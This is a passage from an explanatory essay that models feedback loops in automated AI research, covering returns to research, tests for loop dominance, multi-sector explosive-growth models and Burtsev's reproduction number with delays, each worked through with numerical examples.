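The substitution also implies that more researchers can make up for lower ability. Tadepalli objects that, under this assumption, a large enough group of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Ord says a model like this describes a "labour explosion", in which the number of AI researchers rises but their intelligence may not. He regards it as something of a lower bound, because AI could also do research on making itself more intelligent.

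Efficiency, A, measures the compute needed to reach a given capability, usually by training a model, while research labour, C·A, depends on the compute needed to run one. These two compute requirements may fall at different rates, so Tadepalli adds an elasticity, η (eta), the percentage by which research labour per unit of compute rises when A rises by 1 percent. The returns to research, r, become λη/β, so r would be half as large if η were 0.5 instead of 1. The calculation here sets η to 1, holds C fixed and leaves out experimental compute.

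### Two thresholds

Richardson's definition of dominant polarity asks whether the net flow into a stock rises or falls when the stock rises slightly. With A as the stock, the answer is

change in dA/dt per unit of A = (1 + λ − β) × (growth rate of A).

Efficiency is growing, so the sign depends only on the bracket. By this "level test", reinforcing feedback dominates when 1 + λ − β is positive.

An analyst can equally well choose the logarithm of A as the stock. Equal steps in log A correspond to equal percentage changes in A, so the net flow into log A is the growth rate of A. Dividing the research equation by A gives

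growth rate of A = δ·C^λ·A^(λ−β),

and Richardson's definition then gives

change in the growth rate per unit of log A = (λ − β) × (growth rate of A).

On this "log test", reinforcing feedback dominates only when λ is greater than β, which is the same as r being above 1.

The level test shows whether efficiency rises by a larger amount each year, and the log test shows whether it rises by a larger percentage. Only the log test corresponds to self-sustaining acceleration. If β lies between λ and 1 + λ, efficiency rises by a larger amount each year but by a smaller percentage.

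In one version of Forethought's toy model, each doubling of efficiency takes three times as many papers as the last. In that case, λ is 1, β is about 1.58 and r is about 0.63. Progress slows, but 1 + λ − β is about 0.42, so reinforcing feedback still dominates on the level test.

Dominance never shifts in this model, whichever test the analyst uses. Richardson derives the condition for a shift in any system whose net flow is the stock multiplied by a growth rate that depends on the stock. In the island population, the condition holds at 500 animals. In the AI equation, it holds only if β equals 1 + λ, and then it holds at every level of efficiency, so there is no particular level at which dominance shifts. A shift requires a change in something other than efficiency, such as the exponents or the share of research that AI does.

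### A worked example

Suppose λ is 0.5 and β is 0.8, so r is 0.625. The part of the equation that depends on A is then A^0.7, which an analyst can write as

A^1 × A^0.5 × A^(−0.8).

Each factor represents one way efficiency affects its own growth. The first, with exponent +1, represents compounding, in which a 10 percent improvement adds more efficiency when efficiency is already high. The factor with exponent +0.5 represents the software loop, and the one with exponent −0.8 represents the balancing loop that makes ideas harder to find.

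In a model with one stock, each loop's impact is its exponent multiplied by the growth rate of A. The growth rate is the same for all the loops, so it cancels out of the relative scores, which depend only on the exponents. On the level test, the reinforcing loops account for 1.5 of the total of 2.3, or 65 percent. The log test has no compounding term, because equal percentage changes in A are already equal steps in log A. The balancing loop then accounts for 0.8 of the total of 1.3, or 62 percent.

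| β | r | Test | Compounding | Software loop | Harder ideas | Reinforcing share | Balancing share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.625 | Level | +1 | +0.5 | −0.8 | 65% | 35% |
| 0.8 | 0.625 | Log | none | +0.5 | −0.8 | 38% | 62% |
| 0.4 | 1.25 | Level | +1 | +0.5 | −0.4 | 79% | 21% |
| 0.4 | 1.25 | Log | none | +0.5 | −0.4 | 56% | 44% |

If β is 0.8 and the first doubling of efficiency takes 12 months, the next four take about 15, 18, 22 and 28 months. If β is 0.4, they take about 11.2, 10.4, 9.7 and 9.1 months, and efficiency in the equation becomes infinite after about 15 years.

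Reinforcing feedback dominates in only one of the two cases on the log test, but it has a clear majority in both on the level test. With λ at 0.5, progress begins to accelerate when the reinforcing share on the level test passes 75 percent, whereas the usual rule puts the threshold for dominance at 50 percent.

### The choice of scale

The result of the level test also depends on how the analyst measures progress. Tadepalli points out that the level of technology "has no natural units". For example, a 32-fold rise in efficiency could count as a 32-fold improvement in AI or a much smaller one.

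Suppose an analyst uses an index that doubles whenever efficiency rises 32-fold, which makes it the fifth root of A. In the example with β at 0.8, the index's yearly gain is proportional to its level raised to the power −0.5, so the gains shrink as the index rises. The result of the level test therefore reverses, and balancing feedback dominates, even though the research is unchanged.

For an index equal to A^m, the level test depends on the sign of 1 + (λ − β)/m, which can change with m, while the log test depends on the sign of (λ − β)/m, which is the same for every positive m. Rescaling changes the individual elasticities but not r, so r = 1 remains the threshold for a rising growth rate.

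Some measures of AI are already logarithms. Ord's example is Elo ratings in chess, which are the logarithm of a more basic measure of playing strength. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo, and so exponentially in strength. A level test on Elo is therefore a log test on strength. Taking the logarithm of Elo would make the test much more demanding, because strength can grow faster than exponentially while Elo grows only exponentially.

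Ord shows that growth to infinity in finite time is less sensitive to such choices, because if a quantity grows without limit, so does its logarithm. In Jones's equation with AI labour and fixed compute, this kind of growth occurs exactly when r is above 1, which is another reason to prefer the log test.

### How to divide the equation into loops

The exponent 1 − β represents the whole effect of existing efficiency on further progress, apart from the labour it supplies. The worked example split this effect into +1 for compounding and −β for harder ideas, but an analyst can also treat it as a single contribution. If β is 0.8, that contribution is +0.2, so both remaining contributions in the level test are reinforcing and there is no balancing loop, even though progress is slowing down.

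The division has an even larger effect on the share of the software loop.

| β | Progress | Software loop's share on the level test, 1 − β divided | Software loop's share on the level test, 1 − β kept whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | slows down | 22% | 71% |
| 0.4 | speeds up | 26% | 45% |

If 1 − β is not split, the software loop dominates under the 50 percent rule when progress slows down, but not when it speeds up. The loop is equally strong in both cases, but its share is smaller when progress speeds up because the other contribution is 0.6 instead of 0.2.

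Cunningham and colleagues avoid this problem by keeping 1 − β whole and comparing the total with 1, instead of comparing the loops with one another. In the worked example, when β is 0.8, the total is 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7, so progress slows down. When β is 0.4, the total is 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1, so progress accelerates. Their condition is equivalent to the log test, since 1 + λ − β is above 1 exactly when λ is greater than β. The quantity that the level test counts as a compounding loop is the threshold in their condition.

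Even on the log test, the loops depend on how the analyst divides the equation, because β is a net effect. Suppose the loss of easy ideas contributes −1.1 and the larger stock of discoveries contributes +0.3. β is still −0.8, so the path of progress is the same, but counting the two effects separately lowers the balancing share from 62 to 58 percent. At best, analysts can estimate only the sum from historical figures for research labour and efficiency.

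Dividing a contribution in this way adds the same amount to both sides, in this case 0.3 each to the reinforcing and balancing sides. This moves the shares closer to 50 percent but never past it. Once the analyst has chosen the variable and its scale, how the equation is divided cannot change which side has the majority, but it can change the percentages and whether any single loop dominates.

The methods give no reason to prefer one division over another. Schoenberg and colleagues prove that intermediate steps do not affect loop scores, but their proof covers only steps in series, and dividing 1 − β creates two parallel links. Sato shows that the logistic equation for population growth can contain either two loops or four, depending on the processes it describes.

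Compounding would be a real process in AI research if each new technique cut the compute developers need by some percentage and the savings multiplied. Two techniques that each halve the required compute would then together cut it to a quarter. Researchers could check this by testing techniques separately and in combination. If the savings do not multiply, the +1 comes only from how the analyst wrote the equation.

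### Inputs from outside the loop

The thresholds also assume that compute is fixed, which has not been true of AI research so far. Suppose λ is 0.5 and β is 0.8, but the compute that runs AI researchers grows by 30 percent a year, compounded continuously. Efficiency growth then settles at 50 percent a year. At that rate, extra compute raises the growth rate by 15 percent a year and the software loop raises it by another 25 percent, while the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas lowers it by 40 percent.

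The software loop amplifies the effect of the extra compute, but it cannot sustain the steady exponential growth by itself. If compute stopped growing, the growth rate would immediately begin to fall, by 15 percent a year at first. An observer who saw only the steady growth might still credit the software loop.

If human researchers and AI systems can replace one another and the number of humans is fixed, a 1 percent rise in efficiency raises total labour by about s percent, where s is the fraction of labour that AI supplies. The software loop then contributes λs instead of λ on the log test, so reinforcing feedback dominates when s is greater than β/λ, or 1/r.

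In this version of the model, dominance can shift. With λ at 0.5 and β at 0.4, the loop in which ideas get harder to find dominates until AI supplies 80 percent of research labour, and then the software loop does. With β at 0.8, the required share would be 160 percent, so the software loop never dominates. The shift would come later, or not at all, if some tasks needed people and AI could not make up for a shortage of them.

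An analyst therefore cannot say which loop dominates without first choosing a variable and a scale, justifying the list of loops and stating which inputs stay fixed. Asking whether acceleration is self-sustaining settles most of these choices, because that question concerns the growth rate of efficiency when compute and human labour do not grow. Under full automation, the answer in this model depends only on whether r is above 1. Tadepalli's central estimate is close to 1, and his range of uncertainty extends well above and below 1.

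## Mathematical models with several loops

Jones's equation has one stock, algorithmic efficiency, and the calculation above held computing power fixed. In practice, the investment loop makes computing power and data grow as AI improves. Two groups of economists have built models that combine several loops. Cunningham and colleagues start from Jones's equation and add one loop at a time. Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek start from a model of a whole economy in which several research sectors help one another.

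### From ideas to capability

Cunningham and colleagues draw AI research as a graph. Each arrow runs from an input to something it helps produce, and its strength is the elasticity of that output with respect to the input. A loop's strength is the product of its arrows' strengths. In a system with one stock, progress accelerates by itself when the strengths of all the loops add up to more than 1.

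The simplest graph has one loop, from existing efficiency to new improvements. Its strength is 1 − β in Jones's equation. Past research on industries from agriculture to semiconductors puts this number well below 1, so steady progress has required more and more researchers. Suppose it is 0.2 for AI.

In the software loop, which the paper calls the core loop, higher efficiency raises AI capability, which leads to new improvements. Suppose a 1 percent rise in efficiency raises capability by 0.5 percent, and a 1 percent rise in capability raises the flow of improvements by 0.8 percent. The core loop then has a strength of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, and the total is 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6, so progress slows.

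The same test can be expressed as the ratio of what the core loop supplies to what the first loop lacks to reach the threshold. The first loop falls 0.8 short and the core loop supplies 0.4, so the ratio is 0.5. Progress accelerates when the ratio is above 1. In the fully automated model of the previous section, the ratio is the returns to research, r. The unit in which researchers measure capability does not affect the result.

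Fixed inputs such as human labour and experimental compute add arrows to the graph but no loops, although a shortage of them can still weaken the core loop. *Economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026), a note that two of the paper's authors wrote for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, calls the effect of capability on algorithmic progress the most uncertain relationship in the model.

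The other link in the core loop, from efficiency to capability, can also fail. In an extreme example from the paper's appendix, capability equals training compute multiplied by either efficiency or training compute, whichever is smaller. While efficiency is smaller, every 1 percent gain in efficiency raises capability by 1 percent. Once efficiency overtakes training compute, further gains have no effect until the developer buys more chips. The example reflects evidence that past algorithmic progress has mostly helped large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues add that this may be because budgets were growing, which gave researchers little reason to look for algorithms suited to small runs. If compute stopped growing, AI researchers might look for them.

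### Several stocks at once

Simply adding up the loops no longer works when there are two or more stocks, because each stock can grow at its own rate. The appendix splits algorithmic efficiency into training efficiency, which makes AI more capable, and inference efficiency, which lets the same chips run more AI researchers. Improvements in either one help research on both.

Suppose a 1 percent rise in either stock raises its own inflow by 0.7 percent and the other stock's inflow by 0.4 percent. Neither stock would accelerate without the other, since 0.7 is below 1. But if both stocks rise by 1 percent, each inflow rises by 1.1 percent, and both stocks accelerate. Here 1.1 is the dominant eigenvalue of the matrix of elasticities, a table that gives the effect of every stock on every inflow. In general, if the stocks rise in the right proportions, every inflow rises by the same multiple of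 its own stock's percentage increase, and that multiple is the dominant eigenvalue.

This eigenvalue is calculated from elasticities, so the boundary between slowing and accelerating progress is 1. It was zero in the section on system dynamics because the eigenvalues there were rates of change. In the example, each stock alone falls 0.3 short of 1. Together the two stocks accelerate because the loop through both has a strength of 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, which is greater than the product of the shortfalls, 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09.

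### Adding money

The largest version of the model has five stocks: algorithmic efficiency, training compute, data, experimental compute and inference compute. More capable AI raises output, meaning either gross domestic product (GDP) or one company's revenue, and that output pays for more of every stock except algorithmic efficiency. The table lists each elasticity with a letter and an invented value.

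| Link | Letter | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Existing efficiency to new improvements | a | 0.2 |
| Capability to new improvements | b | 0.8 |
| Efficiency to capability | c | 0.5 |
| Capability to output | d | 0.5 |
| Training compute (0.5) and data (0.1) to capability | u | 0.6 |
| Experimental compute (0.5) and inference compute (0.3) to new improvements | v | 0.8 |

The dominant eigenvalue is above 1 when

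bc/(1 − a) + du + cdv/(1 − a) > 1.

The first term is the core loop, divided by the shortfall that the increasing difficulty of research creates. The second term covers spending on training compute and data, which raise capability directly and so raise output again. This channel could accelerate progress without any algorithmic research. The third term covers spending on experiments and on running AI researchers, which improves algorithms and therefore capability and output. The formula assumes that neither the core loop nor the second channel passes the threshold alone.

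With the values in the table, the three terms are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.25. Their sum is 1.05, which exceeds 1, so progress accelerates. The sum would be 0.55 without the core loop, 0.75 without the second channel, and 0.8 without the third, all below 1. In Sato's terms, all three channels are necessary and none is sufficient, so the acceleration can't be attributed to any one of them.

The result is also sensitive to small changes in the parameters. If a 1 percent rise in capability raised output by 0.4 percent instead of 0.5, the sum would be 0.94. The formula also assumes that the compute and data a developer adds rise in proportion to output. Rising chip prices would break this proportion and shrink both economic terms.

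Cunningham and colleagues estimate only the core loop from data, partly because they expect the larger economic loops to be slower. They tentatively conclude that the loop is below the threshold but getting stronger, and METR describes the estimate as very loose.

### Narrow acceleration and growth spurts

The core loop needs AI that is good at improving algorithms, but that AI may not be good at much else. Cunningham and colleagues therefore separate narrow capabilities, which help with algorithmic research, from broad capabilities, which raise economic output. Only narrow capabilities appear in the condition for accelerating efficiency. Broad capabilities accelerate too if their elasticity with respect to efficiency, meaning how strongly they respond to it, stays the same. If the elasticity falls, the paper adds a negative term equal to its percentage change for each 1 percent rise in efficiency.

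Suppose the loops for efficiency add up to 1.1, and each 1 percent rise in efficiency lowers the elasticity of broad capabilities by 0.3 percent. Efficiency then accelerates because its total is above 1, but the growth of broad capabilities slows because their total is only 0.8 (1.1 minus 0.3). This could happen if practical work required data that better algorithms cannot replace. The authors consider their two-way split a strong simplification. They think a narrow acceleration could plausibly include much of mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check, and that its discoveries might later spread to other work.

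Acceleration can also be temporary. Suppose training a model involves two necessary processes with efficiencies A₁ and A₂, and AI can improve only the second. The compute needed for each process is the inverse of its efficiency, and the two amounts add up, so

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂.

As A₂ improves, the second process uses a smaller share of total compute, so further savings there matter less. The table shows this effect with A₁ set to 1. The last column gives the total strength that the loops through A₂ need for overall efficiency to accelerate.

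| A₂ | Overall efficiency, A | Rise in A from a 1% rise in A₂ | Loop strength needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/9 | 0.1 | 0.9% | 1.1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5% | 1.5 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 0.1% | 1.9 |

The first ninefold improvement in A₂ multiplies overall training efficiency by five. The second multiplies it by only 1.8, and no further improvement in A₂ can take A past 1. The loop runs from A₂ through AI capability and back, so it weakens as A₂'s effect on A shrinks, while the requirement rises. The spurt ends unless AI learns to improve the first process as well.

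A low ceiling has a similar effect. If the low-level code that runs calculations on a chip already uses 50 percent of the chip's capacity, improving that code can at most double efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to verify, such as in running models efficiently, and less with new model architectures. A developer could measure a rising growth rate of efficiency even when the growth spurt is close to ending.

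### A network of research sectors

The matrix condition comes from *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER). Its model belongs to the same family as Jones's equation, but it contains a network of research sectors. Research and automation in one sector make research in the others more productive. Growth becomes "explosive" (faster than exponential) if technological and economic feedback together outweigh diminishing returns.

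*Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2025), an earlier presentation of the work, shows how such a network fits together, starting with an economy without AI. Better technology raises output, output pays for machines and buildings, and this capital helps with production and research. This reinforcing loop is very weak. With the paper's best-guess parameters, ideas get harder to find so quickly that the loop has only about 5 percent of the strength needed for an explosion.

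AI makes the loop stronger because it turns labour into something that money and research can increase. In the model, the quantity of AI labour is the product of software quality, the number of chips and the quality of each chip. AI performs a fraction f of the tasks in each sector, and people perform the rest. Three sectors do research, on software, on chips and on technology in general, and a fourth produces goods and services. If all capital wears out each period, an assumption that simplifies the mathematics, growth is explosive when

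f(software) × r(software) + f(chips) × r(chips) + f(general) × r(general)/α + f(goods) > 1.

Here r is the returns to research in a sector and α is labour's share of income. The first two terms correspond to the software loop and the chip-technology loop. The third combines technological and economic feedback, because general technology raises output, which buys capital, which raises output further. Dividing by α accounts for this repetition. The fourth is an economic loop, in which AI workers produce output that pays for more AI workers.

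The 2025 version sets α to 0.6 and the returns to research to about 1 for software, 5 for chips and 0.32 for general technology. If AI performs the same fraction of tasks in all four sectors, the weights add up to about 7.5, and growth becomes explosive when AI performs a little over 13 percent of tasks. This threshold is low mainly because chips account for two-thirds of the total weight. The high value for chips comes from Moore's law, the decades-long doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. *Discussion of "Is automating AI research enough for a growth explosion?"* (Luk, 2025) shows that cutting the returns for chips from 5 to 2 raises the threshold to about 22 percent. If chip research were not automated, AI would have to perform about 40 percent of tasks in the other sectors.

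In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues report the same 13 percent threshold for the 2026 version and find that automating 8 percent of tasks is enough to double the economy's long-run growth rate. Growth can double below the threshold because the feedback loop still multiplies growth that comes from outside it. A loop with a strength of 0.5 turns each unit of outside growth into 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 and so on, or 2 units in total. With a strength of 0.9, the total is 10. Growth can therefore speed up a lot as automation spreads, even if the economy never reaches the threshold.

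In an earlier note on acceleration, Davidson and colleagues drew on related mathematics by Halperin and Houlden to estimate whether each loop could sustain acceleration by itself. They gave the software loop about a 50 percent chance, the chip-technology loop 65 percent and the chip-production loop 80 percent. They thought acceleration was more likely still with all three loops, as one would expect if the loops' strengths add up.

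### The six-year simulation

The best-known result of the NBER paper comes from a simulation fitted to trends in AI progress. If AI performs all software research but only 5 percent of tasks in the other sectors, the model reaches a singularity, where growth becomes infinite, within six years.

The weights from the 2025 version show roughly where the feedback in this scenario comes from.

| Sector | Share of tasks done by AI | Weight | Contribution |
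|---|---|---|---|
| Software research | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Chip research | 5% | 5.00 | 0.25 |
| Goods and services | 5% | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| General research | 5% | 0.53 | 0.03 |
| Total | | | 1.33 |

Software research accounts for three-quarters of the total, but if the other sectors had no automation, it would sustain only exponential growth at these values. The 5 percent automation in the other sectors moves the economy past the threshold, and most of that effect comes from chip research.

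The result therefore depends heavily on the returns to software research. The 2025 presentation cites estimates of 0.825 for the chess program Stockfish and about 1.3 for other software. The total is 1.15 with the Stockfish estimate and 1.63 with the other. If the returns to software research are below about 0.67, the scenario does not pass the threshold. If the returns for chips are 2 instead of 5, the Stockfish estimate puts the economy almost exactly at the threshold.

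Experimental compute could matter just as much. The 2025 equations for research contain human and AI labour but no separate input for experiments. If AI labour accounted for only half of the effect of research inputs on software, and experiments on a fixed stock of chips accounted for the other half, the software term would fall to 0.5 and the total to 0.83. Growth in the number of chips would make up some of the difference, but the chip and investment loops would have to account for much more of the feedback.

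Whether growth explodes is also a separate question from when it does. According to the authors' column, output in an economy just above the threshold may take many decades to approach infinity. The six-year figure requires quick reinvestment and an economy that is well above the threshold and already growing fast. In the 2025 equations, money spent on chips adds to the stock of chips immediately, with no delay for building a plant or a power station.

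### Tasks that hold up the rest

The assumption that most favours explosive growth concerns how tasks combine. The 13 percent threshold and the six-year simulation both use a Cobb-Douglas function, which multiplies the contributions of different tasks. With this function, the tasks left to humans slow growth but never stop it. If AI does half the tasks, for example, each hundredfold increase in AI labour raises total effective labour tenfold.

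The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one task can make up for another. It is 1 in a Cobb-Douglas function. In the formula for growth spurts, 1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂, it is 0.5, which is why unlimited progress on one process brings only a limited gain. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, calculate how much GDP would rise at different elasticities if machines with infinite productivity took over tasks that make up a third of GDP. GDP rises by 18 percent at an elasticity of 0.3, rises by 50 percent at 0.5, more than triples at 0.75 and becomes infinite at 1.

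Jones and Tonetti use 0.3 in a model where automation leads to new ideas, which lead to more automation. In one version, machines improve as fast as they have in American private business since 1950, and growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. In another, the whole economy improves like the computer industry, and growth explodes, but not until around 2060, when automation reaches the last human tasks. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) draws the same lesson for research. Computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still decide which matrix to invert, and growth accelerates only after the vast majority of such tasks no longer need people.

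Davidson, Halperin and colleagues accept that such bottlenecks are important. As AI labour becomes abundant, each additional unit adds less, so the elasticities along the loops fall and growth trails off, an effect they call endogenous dampening. They show that an explosion is still possible if AI takes over new tasks quickly enough, because each new task gives the abundant AI labour something useful to do. The loop keeps its strength as long as the spread of automation outpaces the dampening. The speed of automation is therefore decisive, and the six-year figure is less applicable because it was calculated without these bottlenecks.

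The model by Jones and Tonetti does not directly test the six-year scenario either. In their model, research uses the same mix of tasks as the production of goods, so AI cannot automate software research while people still do most other work. The slow growth in the model is good evidence about what happens if automation spreads evenly, but it doesn't show whether a fully automated software sector could advance faster than the rest of the economy and then automate it. The elasticity of 0.3 also describes the whole economy, and tasks within AI research may be easier or harder to substitute for one another.

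Luk also objects that new technology often spreads slowly and that the model has no demand side. These objections apply mainly to the economic loop. If people want human company and care, and buy little more of anything else as it gets cheaper, a growing share of spending will go to services that AI does not provide. This shift in spending would weaken the software loop less, because that loop needs compute and research tasks but few customers.

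### Thresholds and current contributions

An eigenvalue threshold is used to tell whether the whole system's progress will eventually accelerate if the elasticities stay as they are and no outside input grows. A loop score instead measures how much of the current change comes from a particular loop, at one moment on one path. Schoenberg and colleagues similarly distinguish a single link's derivative, which measures sensitivity as an elasticity does, from its link score, which measures its actual contribution. *LoopX* (2019), a paper on software for displaying loop scores, compares the score to the force with which a loop pushes on all the stocks it connects.

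The example with a sum of 1.05 shows how much the two measures can differ. Suppose efficiency grows by 50 percent a year, compounded continuously, and compute and data grow at one common rate. With the elasticities in that example, a 1 percent rise in compute and data raises the flow of improvements by 1.28 percent. The table uses the log test and the loop impact formula to divide the change in efficiency's growth rate into three parts.

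| Growth of compute and data | Harder ideas | Core loop | Compute and data | Yearly change in efficiency's growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% a year | −40 (55%) | +20 (27%) | +13 (18%) | falls by 7% |
| 25% a year | −40 (43%) | +20 (22%) | +32 (35%) | rises by 12% |
| 50% a year | −40 (32%) | +20 (16%) | +64 (52%) | rises by 44% |

Every row has the same elasticities and the same dominant eigenvalue, about 1.04. But the balancing loop dominates in the first row, no single influence has a majority in the second, and compute and data dominate in the third. In the first row, the growth rate of efficiency falls for about nine years before rising, even though the system is above the threshold throughout.

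The column for compute and data describes a link, and the loop it belongs to, if any, depends on where the money comes from. If revenue from better AI pays for the chips, their contribution belongs to the investment loop. If investors pay for reasons unrelated to the current models, the chips' contribution is an outside influence, and even a system below the threshold can accelerate for as long as investors keep increasing their spending. Estimating the elasticities would not distinguish these cases, so an analyst also needs data on how fast each stock has grown and where the money came from.

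Hayward points out in *The Concept of Average Loop Impact* that a loop's strength, or gain, also does not fully capture its effect on the stocks it passes through. The core loop is equally strong in all three rows of the table, but its share of the change falls from 27 to 16 percent.

Without outside money, compute and data in the example end up growing about a third as fast as efficiency. If efficiency is growing by 50 percent a year at that point, its growth rate rises by only about 1 percent a year, to about 50.5 percent after the first year. The equations give infinite growth only after about a century.

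## How delays change which loop matters

The thresholds in the previous section show whether feedback can sustain acceleration, but not how soon it has an effect. A better training method may help AI researchers within weeks, while a better chipmaking process may take years to do so. A stronger loop can therefore contribute less to progress for a long time if its delay is long.

### A reproduction number for AI research

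*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, by Mikhail Burtsev of the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences, presents a model that includes delay. It measures research capability by how far the cost of a fixed set of research tasks has fallen, on a logarithmic scale. Suppose a new technique cuts that cost by 1 percent and, if nothing stood in the way, would make later AI research 3 percent more productive. The recursive gain, a, is the ratio of the two, here 3.

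Some of this gain is lost in testing, training and deployment. The share that survives is called the operational closure, χ (chi). If χ is 80 percent, later research becomes 2.4 percent more productive. Closure differs from autonomy, so a company whose staff check AI-written code quickly can have high closure. A fully automated system has low closure if its results fail evaluation or never reach the next model.

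Meanwhile, the 1 percent advance uses up some of the easier ideas and makes further progress harder, say by 2 percent. This is the hardening of the research frontier, σ (sigma), here 2. Burtsev's reproduction number compares the two effects:

R = χa/σ = (0.8 × 3)/2 = 1.2.

Each gain leads to a larger one when R is above 1, and the effects die out when R is below 1. Jones's equation with AI labour and fixed compute is a special case. If capability is the logarithm of algorithmic efficiency and closure is complete, the recursive gain is λ and the hardening is β, so R equals λ/β, the returns to research.

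### What a delay changes

Let y be a small lead in capability, such as the lead from one extra discovery. In the model it changes at the rate

dy/dt = vσ × [R × y(t − τ) − y(t)],

where v is the speed of progress and τ (tau) is the delay. The lead makes the next step harder immediately, but it helps research only after the delay.

If the lead stays constant, y(t − τ) equals y(t), and the bracket is zero only when R is 1. Neither the length of the delay nor v, which multiplies both effects, changes this threshold. More money or staff can therefore speed up progress without making it self-amplifying, and fast progress is not evidence that R is above 1.

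The delay does affect how fast the lead grows. If it grows at a steady rate k, the equation becomes

k = vσ × [R × e^(−kτ) − 1].

Without a delay, k is vσ × (R − 1), which rises without limit as research gets faster. With a delay of τ, k approaches ln(R)/τ as vσ rises but never exceeds it. At this limit, the lead multiplies by R once per delay. Only a shorter delay or a higher R can raise the limit.

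### A weak fast loop and a strong slow one

Suppose a software loop has an R of 1.2 and a delay of three months, while a hardware loop has an R of 2 and a delay of three years. In the long run, the software loop grows at ln(1.2)/0.25, or 0.73 a year, and the hardware loop at ln(2)/3, or 0.23 a year. After three years, the software loop has multiplied a small lead by about 9, while the hardware loop has only doubled it. The hardware loop would need an R of about 9 to grow as fast.

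If both loops acted on the same capability, growth at the limit would be 1.07 a year, and 92 percent of the feedback would come through software. The hardware loop would contribute little because it responds to the lead from three years earlier, when that lead was a twenty-fifth of its current size.

However, the software loop leads only if research is fast enough. The table shows each loop's growth rate on its own at different values of vσ, assuming for simplicity that vσ is the same for both loops.

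| vσ, per year | Software loop (R = 1.2, 3 months) | Hardware loop (R = 2, 3 years) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 0.52 | 0.22 |
| No limit | 0.73 | 0.23 |

The loops change order when vσ reaches about 1.3 a year. In Jones's equation, vσ is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency multiplied by β. Efficiency improved 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, a growth rate of 0.94 a year, so with β at 0.8, vσ is about 0.75, below the crossover. Chan and colleagues use a doubling time of 4.5 months and a β of about 1, which gives a vσ of about 1.9, above the crossover. It is therefore unclear which of these invented loops would lead at recent research speeds, but faster research favours the software loop.

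The table also shows that when vσ is 1, the software loop grows slowly mainly because it is weak, and the hardware loop mainly because of its delay. Removing the delay altogether would raise the software loop's growth rate only from 0.15 to 0.20, but it would raise the hardware loop's rate from 0.18 to 1.

Even when research is very fast, the hardware loop could grow faster than the software loop if software ideas get harder to find. In the limit of very fast research, the two loops grow equally fast once the software loop's R has fallen to 1.06, and below 1 the software loop no longer amplifies anything. The hardware loop would also be faster if the software delay rose above about nine and a half months, or if AI and robots cut the hardware delay to less than about eleven months. But the hardware delay could get longer instead, which would favor the software loop. *Compute scaling will slow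 down due to increasing lead times*, from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, estimates that each tenfold increase in the scale of compute adds about a year to lead times.

Software progress could also run into a shortage of chips. In one of Burtsev's scenarios, advanced AI needs ever more compute to run, while the available compute grows at 25 percent a year. If there is eight times as much compute as the first human-level systems need, chips never hold up progress. If there is only twice as much, the supply of chips later sets the pace of progress, even though the software loop's R has not changed.

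### A frontier that ends amplification

Burtsev also considers a research approach that can take AI only up to a limit, or frontier. Progress gets harder as capability nears it. In his main example, hardening is 2 at the start, 4 halfway to the frontier and 20 at 90 percent of the way. Closure rises from a half towards 1 as AI improves, so R can rise at first, but it eventually falls towards zero.

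In his simulations, artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning broadly human-level AI, is halfway to the frontier and superintelligence is 80 percent of the way there. The feedback delay is six months. The table adds R's highest value in each case, calculated from his formula.

| Recursive gain, a | Highest R | Years to AGI | Years to superintelligence | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 24.0 | 96.0 | 72.0 |
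| 0.5 | 0.18 | 21.4 | 74.1 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 1.06 | 12.9 | 24.7 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 11.1 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 4.95 | 0.45 |

Burtsev set the first row to match expert surveys that put AGI around 2050, and he has no direct estimates of the recursive gain or of how fast the frontier hardens, so the dates are not forecasts. Comparing the rows is more useful. With a gain of 0.5, R never comes near 1, yet feedback brings superintelligence forward by 22 years. With a gain of 3, R is above 1 only between about 11 and 30 percent of the way to the frontier. Amplification ends well before AGI, but the capability it added remains and shortens the time to later milestones.

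In the last row, AI goes from AGI to superintelligence in less time than one trip around the loop takes. This is possible because the delay limits how fast improvements compound, not how much progress a large research effort can make in six months. So a long generation time does not guarantee a slow transition.

A new architecture or training method could move the frontier outwards and raise R again. Progress might then come in several bursts, each ending when researchers exhaust one approach.

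### Loops that run through several organisations

Companies also learn from one another's papers, products and former staff. Burtsev represents this with a matrix of reproduction numbers. Each number measures one company's effect on itself or on another company. As in the models of several research sectors, the matrix's dominant eigenvalue determines whether the whole system amplifies improvements.

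Suppose three companies each have an R of 0.6 on their own, which is too low to sustain amplification. If each also gains 0.3 from each of the other two, every company's total is 1.2, and the three together are above the threshold. Measurements inside a single company could miss this, because part of the loop runs through its competitors.

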